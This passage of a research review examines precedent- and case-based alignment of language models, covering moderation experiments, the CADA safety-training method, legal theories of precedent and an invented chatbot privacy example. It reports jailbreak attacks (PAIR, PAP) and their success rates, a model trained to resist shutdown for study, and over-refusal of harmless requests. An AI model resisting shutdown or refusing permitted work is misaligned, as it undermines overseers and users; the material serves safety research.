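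Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. In the first, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments. In the second, 60 people rated how toxic social media posts were on a five-point scale. One group of raters had only seen toxic posts, and the other had also been targets of them. For comparison, participants made other decisions using written rules instead of cases, either the community's guidelines or the instructions for rating toxicity. Language models also did both tasks, with cases and with rules.

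The score was the share of decisions that matched those already on record for the same group. The table shows how many percentage points higher the score was with 15 retrieved cases than with rules.

| Group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Saw toxic posts, not a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Saw toxic posts and was a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
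| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These gains are large, but the precedents and the test cases came from the same records, so the precedents showed where each group drew the line, which the written rules often did not. This helps if the aim is to match a community's habits. The gains do not show that the decisions were better, because if a community had always removed one side's comments unfairly, the model would accurately predict more unfair removals.

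AmItheAsshole is a forum where people ask others to judge their conduct. Chen and Zhang suggest that the cases had less to clarify there because the moderators tolerated doubtful comments.

Chen and Zhang also asked whether precedents have to bind. After sorting the cases, each participant gave a final decision, which could depart from the selected precedents. In the four groups that had gained from cases, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with the rules. Chen and Zhang conclude that the binding step is important. However, they compared binding and free decisions only with the rules and did not report a test of one against the other, which weakens the evidence. In AmItheAsshole, by contrast, free decisions beat the rules by 20 points. They ran this test only with people, because the cases together did not fit into the language model's prompt.

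The paper's summary also recommends retrieving more cases, but the detailed results are less clear. Accuracy stopped improving at three cases in one group and at five in another, but was still improving at ten in the Games community. Differences between neighbouring numbers of cases were not significant, and accuracy was unpredictable with only one or three cases.

The method departs from legal practice in each of its first two steps. The first step retrieves cases by textual similarity, so in the lock dispute it would probably rank another dispute about locks above case A, which was about glue. Chen and Zhang treat textual similarity as a reasonable stand-in for relevance where nobody has indexed the cases. The second step sets a case aside for any critical difference, whereas HYPO and CATO let a side use only differences that help it.

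The bigger loss is the reason a case applies, which the record never includes. Chen and Zhang left reasons out so that the people sorting the cases would not have to write arguments. One comment in their sorting tool invited readers to join a chat group for a game. Suppose a moderator removes it and marks an earlier removal as the precedent. The earlier comment may have been removed because it was an advertisement, was off topic or linked to an outside site. If a later comment links to a news report, only the last of these reasons applies, and a moderator cannot tell from the record whether to remove that comment too.

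The same gap affects the preference data that developers often train on, in which people choose the better of two answers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a single choice may rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Horty's reason model could not use either kind of record, because it starts from the reason the court gave.

### Long rules against short rules with cases

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the use of cases in handling requests for dangerous help. They started from deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI described in 2024 for its o-series reasoning models. Developers write detailed safety rules, and a model reasons about which rules bear on a request before answering. Another model filters out poor examples of this reasoning, and the developers train on the rest.

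Jin and colleagues suspected that long lists of rules make a model rigid. In their example, an instructor wants students to practise attacking a simple website that the class hosts. A model that follows the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would refuse to help, although a sensible person would ask whether the exercise was contained and whether others could easily reuse the code.

They compared two prompts. One contained long rules on when to refuse, covering twelve categories of hazard. The other contained illustrative cases and short, general rules, such as reflecting well on social norms and the law. They tested the prompts on two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-3, which answers directly, and on Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model from the company Ruliad. All three models date from 2024.

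The models rarely gave harmful answers when no one tried to trick them. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording a harmful request until it works. PAP adds persuasive misrepresentation to the request.

| Model | Attack | No safety prompt | Long rules | Short rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | PAIR | 44% | 78% | 72% |
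| LLaMA-3-8B | PAP | 19% | 62% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | PAIR | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | PAP | 39% | 51% | 39% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 84% | 56% | 48% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAP | 49% | 27% | 20% |

The prompt with cases did better than the prompt with long rules in every row. But both prompts left LLaMA-3-8B much more vulnerable than no prompt, and PAP's success rate nearly tripled even with the cases. The larger LLaMA also became easier to attack with PAIR. Deepthought was the only model that resisted both attacks better with either prompt, and Jin and colleagues suggest that its separate reasoning stage explains this. Developers therefore cannot assume that adding cases to a prompt makes a model safer.

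The long rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. For instance, a model could refuse to answer a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company because of the word "eliminate".

The two prompts differ in the length and detail of their rules as well as in the cases, so the improvement might have come from dropping the long rules. To separate the two effects, Jin and colleagues would have needed to test a prompt with the short rules alone, and ideally another with the long rules and the cases.

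In their next experiment, they fine-tuned the two small models (trained them further) on 500 examples of reasoning about harmful requests. Reasoning from short rules and cases worked somewhat better than reasoning from detailed rules. For LLaMA-3-8B, it cut the success rate of PAIR from 44 to 30 per cent, while detailed rules cut it to 38 per cent. For Deepthought, the gap was about one percentage point. Training a model to refuse at once, with no reasoning, gave better protection than the cases in three of the four tests under attack, but the model then refused too many harmless requests.

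### Rewarding refusals that come with reasoning

Jin and colleagues' full method, CADA (case-augmented deliberative alignment), replaces the fixed examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a score. The model sees a harmful request together with the short rules and some cases from the same category of hazard. It writes its reasoning and then its answer, and gets one of three scores:

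- −1 if it complies with the request
- 0 if it refuses without any reasoning
- 1 if it refuses after reasoning

The training then adjusts the model to maximise

> E[ (r − r̄) − β · D(new model ‖ old model) ]

Here E is the average over requests and answers, r is the score, and r̄ is a running average of recent scores, which makes learning steadier. D measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the original model, and the weight β = 0.01 sets the size of the penalty for that drift. The penalty matters because the model should refuse every training request, so a model that refused everything after superficial reasoning would get the maximum score.

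The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on the StrongREJECT test and the share of harmless requests that the model answered on XSTest, which tests for excessive refusals.

| Model and training | PAIR | PAP | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, no further training | 44.4% | 19.4% | 88.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned on reasoning with cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 85.2% |
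| LLaMA-3-8B, CADA | 20.4% | 8.1% | 89.1% |
| Deepthought-8B, no further training | 84.0% | 48.7% | 88.8% |
| Deepthought-8B, fine-tuned on reasoning with cases | 78.6% | 31.1% | 86.6% |
| Deepthought-8B, CADA | 76.2% | 23.0% | 91.2% |

CADA at least halved the success rate of both attacks on LLaMA-3-8B without making the model refuse more harmless requests. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. These are good results for 500 training requests. PAIR still succeeded against Deepthought about three times out of four.

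It is unclear how much of this is due to the cases. All the trained models in this comparison learned from the same short rules and cases, so the table shows the value of reinforcement learning, not precedent. The score gives full marks for any reasoning that ends in a refusal, whether or not the model compared the request with a case. The cases are also precedents only in a loose sense, because they illustrate good and bad behaviour but no method checks whether the model's later answers are consistent with them.

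A long list in the prompt is not the best way to use principles either. In *Reflect* (2026), a model first answers with a constitution in its prompt and then reasons further, guided by the principles. On a set of safety requests, the extra reasoning cut a Claude model's violation rate from 47.3 to 13.3 per cent and a GPT model's from 7.7 to 3.5 per cent. The baseline was the same constitution without the extra reasoning, so the experiment does not show how well cases would have worked.

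### Dworkin against Sunstein

Caputo approaches the choice between principles and cases through two American legal theorists. Ronald Dworkin held that a judge should look for principles that fit the past decisions, then choose the interpretation that shows the law in its best moral light. Cass Sunstein argued that lawyers mostly reason by analogy from settled cases. He held that people can often agree on a result while disagreeing about the reasons, and he called this an incompletely theorized agreement.

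Caputo compares Constitutional AI to Dworkin's theory. General training on text corresponds to finding what fits the past, and training on the constitution to choosing what is morally best. He admits that the comparison is rough, because Dworkin's judge rejects interpretations that express no principle of justice, whereas a model in general training absorbs whatever patterns its text contains. Sunstein's theory corresponds to case-based alignment, and Feng and colleagues cite Sunstein.

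Principles stated in general words leave a lot for the model to interpret. Caputo discusses an experiment in which researchers replaced a detailed constitution with roughly one instruction, to do what is good for humanity. It worked surprisingly well, though more specific principles gave better control over particular behaviours. As the researchers acknowledged, the model has to work out what is good for humanity, and its interpretation depends in some complicated way on its training text. Principles can also conflict. Dworkin's judge has higher principles for such conflicts, for example that the majority's opinion counts for less when basic rights are at stake, and Caputo thinks an AI constitution needs higher principles too.

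Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so a collection of decisions does not determine which similarities matter. A model might infer this from enough examples, but it might need examples of nearly every situation. Feng and colleagues asked experts to choose the dimensions for comparing cases, which Caputo criticises for leaving out everyone else's view of what matters. Sunstein later accepted that analogies need principles to guide them.

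Caputo proposes combining principles with decided cases. Members of the public would first choose or write principles, as about a thousand people did in an earlier experiment by Anthropic. A language model would then generate cases in which it is unclear how a principle applies, and the same people would decide them and explain their decisions. Cases that involve several principles would go to people who had chosen different ones. If they reached the same result, the developers could use it as a fixed point even though the people disagreed about why.

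The proposal addresses a real gap by collecting reasons along with decisions, which Chen and Zhang did not do. But removing the experts seems a mistake, because few members of the public would think to ask, as a lawyer would, whether a game's advertisers share data with the company. Developers could let the public add to the experts' dimensions and vote on them. Caputo says that only experiments can show which of his suggestions would improve alignment. He began working with the University of Washington team after writing the essay, so he is not a detached judge of their approach.

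### Examples with and without reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports the main experimental result against relying on examples. Training Claude, the company's model, on demonstrations of good behaviour was often not enough to make it behave well in situations unlike those in its training. The most successful methods taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or gave it fuller descriptions of its intended character. Anthropic's impression is that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that using both works best.

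This evidence comes from a developer studying its own models, but *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested the same idea on a small scale with Alibaba's Qwen models. The experiments trained models with about four billion parameters in three behaviours. The first was putting the final answer in a box, which the models learned on mathematics problems and then had to apply to other questions. The second was showing concern for animal welfare where it was relevant. The third was resisting shutdown, a bad behaviour that researchers induced to study it. Training that included the reason for a behaviour generalised better than training on examples alone.

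These findings count against training on examples without reasons. A court's opinion contains the reason as well as the facts and the outcome, which makes it closer to the training that worked. Some of Anthropic's successful material was also about particular situations, including fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably and, according to Anthropic's technical account, conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces a difficult ethical choice.

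The results also fit those of Jin and colleagues, who trained their models on written reasoning in both conditions. A more conclusive experiment would give one model a set of reasoned decisions, give another the same reasons as general principles, and test both on new situations.

### Examples in published behaviour policies

Developers' policies for how their models should act already combine principles with examples. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude, and mostly describes considerations to weigh instead of fixed rules. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany judges that the document nevertheless gives concrete guidance, citing its many examples of choices as well as its definitions, its ranking of priorities and a few absolute prohibitions.

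OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, illustrated many of its rules with sample exchanges showing better and worse answers. Jin and colleagues took only safety-related rules from that version for their long prompt, so they tested cases against rules alone, not against the mixture of rules and examples that OpenAI had published.

In these documents the examples explain the principles and have no authority of their own. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority, and all other training must be consistent with its wording and spirit. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude also uses the constitution to generate many of the training examples, including conversations in which the document might be relevant, answers that respect it, and rankings of possible answers.

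This is efficient, and it keeps the examples consistent with the policy. But a model that writes its own examples has to interpret the vague parts of the constitution first, so the examples repeat its interpretation and cannot correct it. In court, by contrast, disputes come from outside, and a judge has to decide each one even if the written rules don't cover it.

The two arrangements also treat doubtful decisions differently. Suppose a training example shows a model softening bad news for a grieving user, and reviewers later conclude that the answer was dishonest. Under Anthropic's policy, the constitution's honesty requirement should override the example. A lower court would have to follow a doubtful precedent from a higher court or find a relevant difference between the cases.

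## The reason model applied to an AI model's behaviour policy

*Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (Canavotto and Horty, 2022) proposed that people decide particular cases for a machine and give their reasons. The reason model would turn those decisions into priorities that constrain later decisions, giving the decided cases an authority that the examples in developers' policies lack.

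The two usual ways of giving a machine norms both have a serious drawback. If designers write the norms by hand, they have to foresee every circumstance that might matter. Training a system on examples avoids that work, but makes it hard to tell which norms the system has learned. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Delphi, a system that learned from 1.7 million moral judgements by crowd workers. It predicted such judgements accurately but had systematic biases.

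The University of Maryland's *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), the abstract of a talk by Canavotto, describes norms built from cases as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". Nobody has to write the full set of norms in advance, because each ruling settles a little more of it. Different people can make the rulings, as the parents Jo and Jack did about ice cream. She discusses a robot childminder as an application. According to the seminar report *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), she was continuing the work with Horty and Eric Pacuit.

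Horty also co-leads AXAIS, a project that, according to the Vienna science fund WWTF, aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions. Traffic codes probably need such decisions. Louise Dennis, who formalised the British Highway Code with colleagues, pointed out at the seminar that it contains rules like "be considerate to other road users", which rely on norms outside the code.

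### Agents that learn from rulings

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes an artificial agent that learns from a "moral judge". In its example, the agent has one reason to wait in front of a bridge and another to rescue a drowning person. It hasn't ranked these reasons, so it chooses at random and waits. The judge then tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The agent adds a rule linking that reason to a rescue, if it doesn't already have one, and ranks it above the rule for waiting. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses the same feedback, and the agent applies it in every later situation with the same morally relevant facts.

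Jahn and colleagues put this kind of feedback into GRACE, a design that can be wrapped around almost any AI agent. A Moral Module determines which types of action are permissible, the agent chooses how to act within those limits, and a Guard blocks any other action. A Moral Advisor comments on particular actions, saying what the agent should have done instead and why. Their running example is a language model working as a therapist, which has to protect confidentiality but also intervene when a patient may come to harm. They leave evaluation to later work, though they mention proof-of-concept versions for reinforcement learning and for language models.

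### Two privacy rulings and a mayor's address

None of these works applies the reason model to a chatbot's privacy rules, so the rulings in this example are invented. Suppose a developer's policy tells its chatbot to respect people's privacy, and reviewers use four factors to decide what that requires.

| Factor | Favours |
|---|---|
| a1: the person holds public office | Answering |
| a2: the information is already published | Answering |
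| d1: the person has not agreed | Declining |
| d2: the information would locate the person's home | Declining |

In the shares ruling, an invented example, a user asks a chatbot which companies a government minister owns shares in. A public register lists them (a2), but the minister has not agreed to discuss them (d1). The reviewers decide that the chatbot should answer because the minister holds public office (a1).

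In the singer ruling, an invented case, a fan asks a chatbot for a retired singer's address, which an old magazine printed. The singer has said that people may ask anything about her life, so only a2 and d2 are present. The reviewers decide the chatbot should decline because the answer would locate her home (d2).

The shares ruling ranks a1 above d1, and the singer ruling ranks d2 above a2. Now a user asks for a mayor's home address. The address appears in a published planning application, and the mayor has not agreed to its release, so all four factors are present.

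| Response | Reason | Priority it would set | Conflicting ruling | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | a1 | a1 over d1 and d2 | None | Yes |
| Answer | a2 | a2 over d1 and d2 | Singer | No |
| Answer | a1 and a2 | a1 with a2 over d1 and d2 | None | Yes |
| Decline | d1 | d1 over a1 and a2 | Shares | No |
| Decline | d2 | d2 over a1 and a2 | None | Yes |
| Decline | d1 and d2 | d1 with d2 over a1 and a2 | None | Yes |

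The reviewers may therefore decide either way, but they can't release the address merely because somebody has published it, or withhold it merely because the mayor hasn't agreed.

The rulings' reason also determines how many of the 16 possible combinations of the four factors they settle and how many they leave open. This table counts the settled combinations.

| Decision about the mayor | Must answer | Must decline | Open |
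|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Answer because of a1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer because of a1 and a2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Decline because of d2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Decline because of d1 and d2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

If the reviewers decline because of d2, they rank d2 above a1 and a2 together, and so above a1 alone. When a later request has only a1 and d2, the chatbot must decline, because answering would rank a1 above d2.

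That result can be wrong. A councillor might want residents to visit her at home and agree to the release of her unpublished address. Only a1 and d2 are present, so the chatbot must refuse to share it. This happens because, in the list of factors, agreement removes a reason for declining but never counts as a reason for answering. The reviewers could add a factor for people who ask the chatbot to share their address. They could also have based their refusal of the mayor's request on d1 and d2 together, which would have left the councillor's request open.

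Answering the mayor's request because of a1 alone would be worse. The chatbot would then have to reveal any officeholder's home address it could find, even if the address was unpublished and the officeholder had not agreed to its release.

Some methods would decide the mayor's request without asking the reviewers. The agent at the bridge chooses at random when its rules conflict and are unranked, as a1 and d2 are. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), which cites Canavotto and Horty's paper, instead estimates how much each reason weighs. It reports accuracy of at least 95 per cent under reasonable conditions, and at least 80 per cent when the training cases cover only a small share of the possible ones. Its method also handles noisy and even inconsistent cases, which the original reason model does not.

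But the two rulings here fit quite different sets of weights. If a1 weighs 3, a2 and d1 weigh 1 each, and d2 weighs 2, both rulings come out right and the chatbot should answer the mayor's request, by 4 to 3. If d2 weighs 4 instead, both rulings still come out right, but the chatbot should decline, by 5 to 4. If a program settled on one set of weights, developers would not see that nobody had made this choice. With the reason model, a developer can see that the rulings leave the request open and send it to the reviewers.

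### When the user supplies the facts

A court hears evidence from both sides before it decides which factors are present, but a chatbot usually hears only from the user. A stalker can write that he is the mayor's brother and that the mayor has agreed, and the mayor isn't there to object. Even a language model that found factors in text perfectly would record the agreement, because the stalker's message includes it.

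Jahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty. Their Moral Advisor usually sees only some of the facts, and not necessarily the same ones the agent sees, but they leave this out of their formal description for clarity.

It is probably best to base factors on what the chatbot can check. It can read its own draft to see whether it contains an address (d2). With a search tool, it can often confirm that someone holds office (a1) or that information is published (a2). Only d1 depends on the user's word, so the reviewers could rule that an unsupported claim of agreement does not remove it. That ruling would apply to everyone who might send the message, so it would also disadvantage honest users, such as an assistant to the mayor who really does have permission.

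The reviewers' reason also affects whether the stalker can gain by lying about the agreement. If they declined the mayor's request because of d2 alone, the lie gains him nothing. If they declined it because of d1 and d2 together, a successful lie removes d1, and his request is open again, just as the honest councillor's is under that reason.

### Factors that change sides

The reason model requires each factor to always favour the same side, but some privacy factors can favour either. A minister's public office is a good reason to discuss their shares, but it may be a reason to withhold their home address, since officeholders attract people with grudges. Similarly, the fact that an address is already public may favour sharing it if it appears in a planning register, but may favour withholding it if a hacker posted it to encourage harassment.

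Second-order reasons, which Aleks Knoks discussed at the 2023 seminar, help with the hacker. They are reasons for or against treating something else as a reason, so the hacker's motive could be a reason not to count the publication at all. But Ciabattoni and colleagues include Knoks's argument that Horty's logic doesn't yet represent such reasons properly. A second-order reason would also only stop a2 from counting, whereas the publication seems to strengthen the case for declining.

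The alternative is to describe the factors more precisely. The reviewers could replace a1 with "the information bears on how the person does a public job", which is true of the minister's shares but not of the mayor's address. The mayor's request then has only a2, d1 and d2, so the singer ruling requires the chatbot to decline. This settles the mayor's request, which was open before, without a new ruling.

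The outcome seems right, but the reviewers have changed what the shares ruling requires. Under the old wording, the chatbot had to answer a question about a minister's published medical history, and under the new wording it does not. By Horty's standard this counts as overruling, because it removes priorities that the earlier ruling set. Developers should therefore treat a change to the factor list as seriously as a change to a ruling.

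### Partial answers

Many requests call for something between an answer and a refusal, such as general advice or a follow-up question. In Feng and colleagues' procedure, crowd workers rate each type of response separately, so they can judge several appropriate for the same request.

A developer can allow partial answers while keeping only two outcomes, yes and no, by treating each piece of information in a request as a separate case. Suppose the user wants to write to the mayor. The mayor's office address is published and doesn't locate the home, so its factors are a1, a2 and d1, the same as in the shares ruling, and the chatbot must give it. If the reviewers have ruled against releasing the home address, the user gets only the office address.

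Splitting a request into parts can also hide a danger. The mayor's neighbourhood, a photograph of the front door and the name of the café opposite may each be harmless, but together they reveal where the mayor lives. Whoever decides whether d2 applies has to consider the whole conversation.

A follow-up question isn't a piece of information, so this method doesn't cover it. GRACE can cover it, because its Moral Advisor can name any type of action as the one the agent should have taken, including "ask why the user needs the address". In such a system, a factor supports a type of action instead of one of two sides. The designers then have to specify which actions exclude each other, and precedents become harder to compare.

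### Who may overrule a ruling

Like a lower court, a chatbot should be able to distinguish a ruling but not overrule it. Even distinguishing is risky, because a chatbot that could add factors to the list could avoid any ruling by adding one that sets the new case apart. It would be safer to let only the reviewers add factors and have the chatbot refer unlisted facts to them.

It is less clear whether earlier rulings bind the reviewers themselves. Jahn and colleagues make the Moral Advisor the highest authority, and allow it to be a user, an expert committee, a set of principles from a public process, or a mixture. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, later feedback can demand the opposite ranking from the one the agent has learned. The latest ruling then prevails, and earlier ones don't bind the judge.

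Courts also face limits on departing from their own decisions, though Caputo points out that these are not absolute. In *Dobbs* (2022) the United States Supreme Court called following precedent a norm but not "an inexorable command". A developer that can withdraw any ruling at any time faces no such limit, so its rulings do not bind it the way precedent binds a court.

This objection matters if the aim is to restrain the developer, but rulings can make the chatbot consistent even if the developer is free to change them. The consistency test identifies the ruling that a new decision contradicts, so reviewers who want to release the councillor's address have to withdraw that ruling or add a factor, and other people can ask them why.

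Reviewers will also contradict each other, especially when there are many. Suppose two of them decide the councillor's request on the same day, one answering because of a1 and the other declining because of d2. The generalised reason model in Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* can limit the effect of this contradiction. The conflict between a1 and d2 remains, but a1 still outranks d1, so the chatbot must answer questions about ministers' shares.

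Caputo mentions another arrangement that might be worth trying. Under the civil law doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*, something like binding precedent emerges only after a long series of similar decisions. A single careless reviewer then couldn't set the policy on home addresses, but the chatbot would have little guidance until reviewers had decided enough similar requests.

### Stating a constraint and enforcing it

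Even a perfect set of rulings has no effect if the chatbot does not follow it. At the 2023 seminar, Jan Broersen argued that language models like ChatGPT can answer ethical questions but do not base their own behaviour on that knowledge, and that existing safeguards did little to change this. His argument concerned the models of early 2023, and the seminar report includes no experimental results for it. Developers have since trained models to reason before they answer, but many attacks still succeeded in the experiments by Jin and colleagues.

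Developers can at least measure the gap. The link that Liu and colleagues proved between consistent precedents and classifiers suggests a test, though they did not propose it for chatbots. Testers could write requests for all 16 combinations of the privacy factors, in several wordings, and record the responses. The shares and singer rulings determine the required response for eight combinations, but the other eight can still reveal a fault. If the chatbot releases the mayor's address without agreement but withholds it when the mayor has agreed, its behaviour fits no consistent set of rulings, because agreement strengthens the case for answering.

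Passing the tests would show only that the chatbot complied on the requests the testers tried. A policy with as many factors as CATO would have far too many combinations of factors to test, and a user can phrase each combination in many ways.

GRACE puts the rulings and the Guard outside the agent, so it does not rely on the agent's obedience. Work cited by Jahn and colleagues gives this separation some support, since adding explicit moral reasoning to Delphi made it more consistent and harder to mislead. But the Guard has to recognise that a particular text amounts to revealing where someone lives, and Jahn and colleagues accept that matching particular acts to general types is not trivial. If a second language model does the matching, the safeguard depends on a trained network again.

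The network would have a narrower task, however. Whether a draft reveals where the mayor lives is easier to judge than whether it respects the mayor's privacy, and a person can check the answer. The network would not control the rulings, so a persuasive user could mislead the Guard about the facts but could not talk it into ranking a1 and d2 differently.
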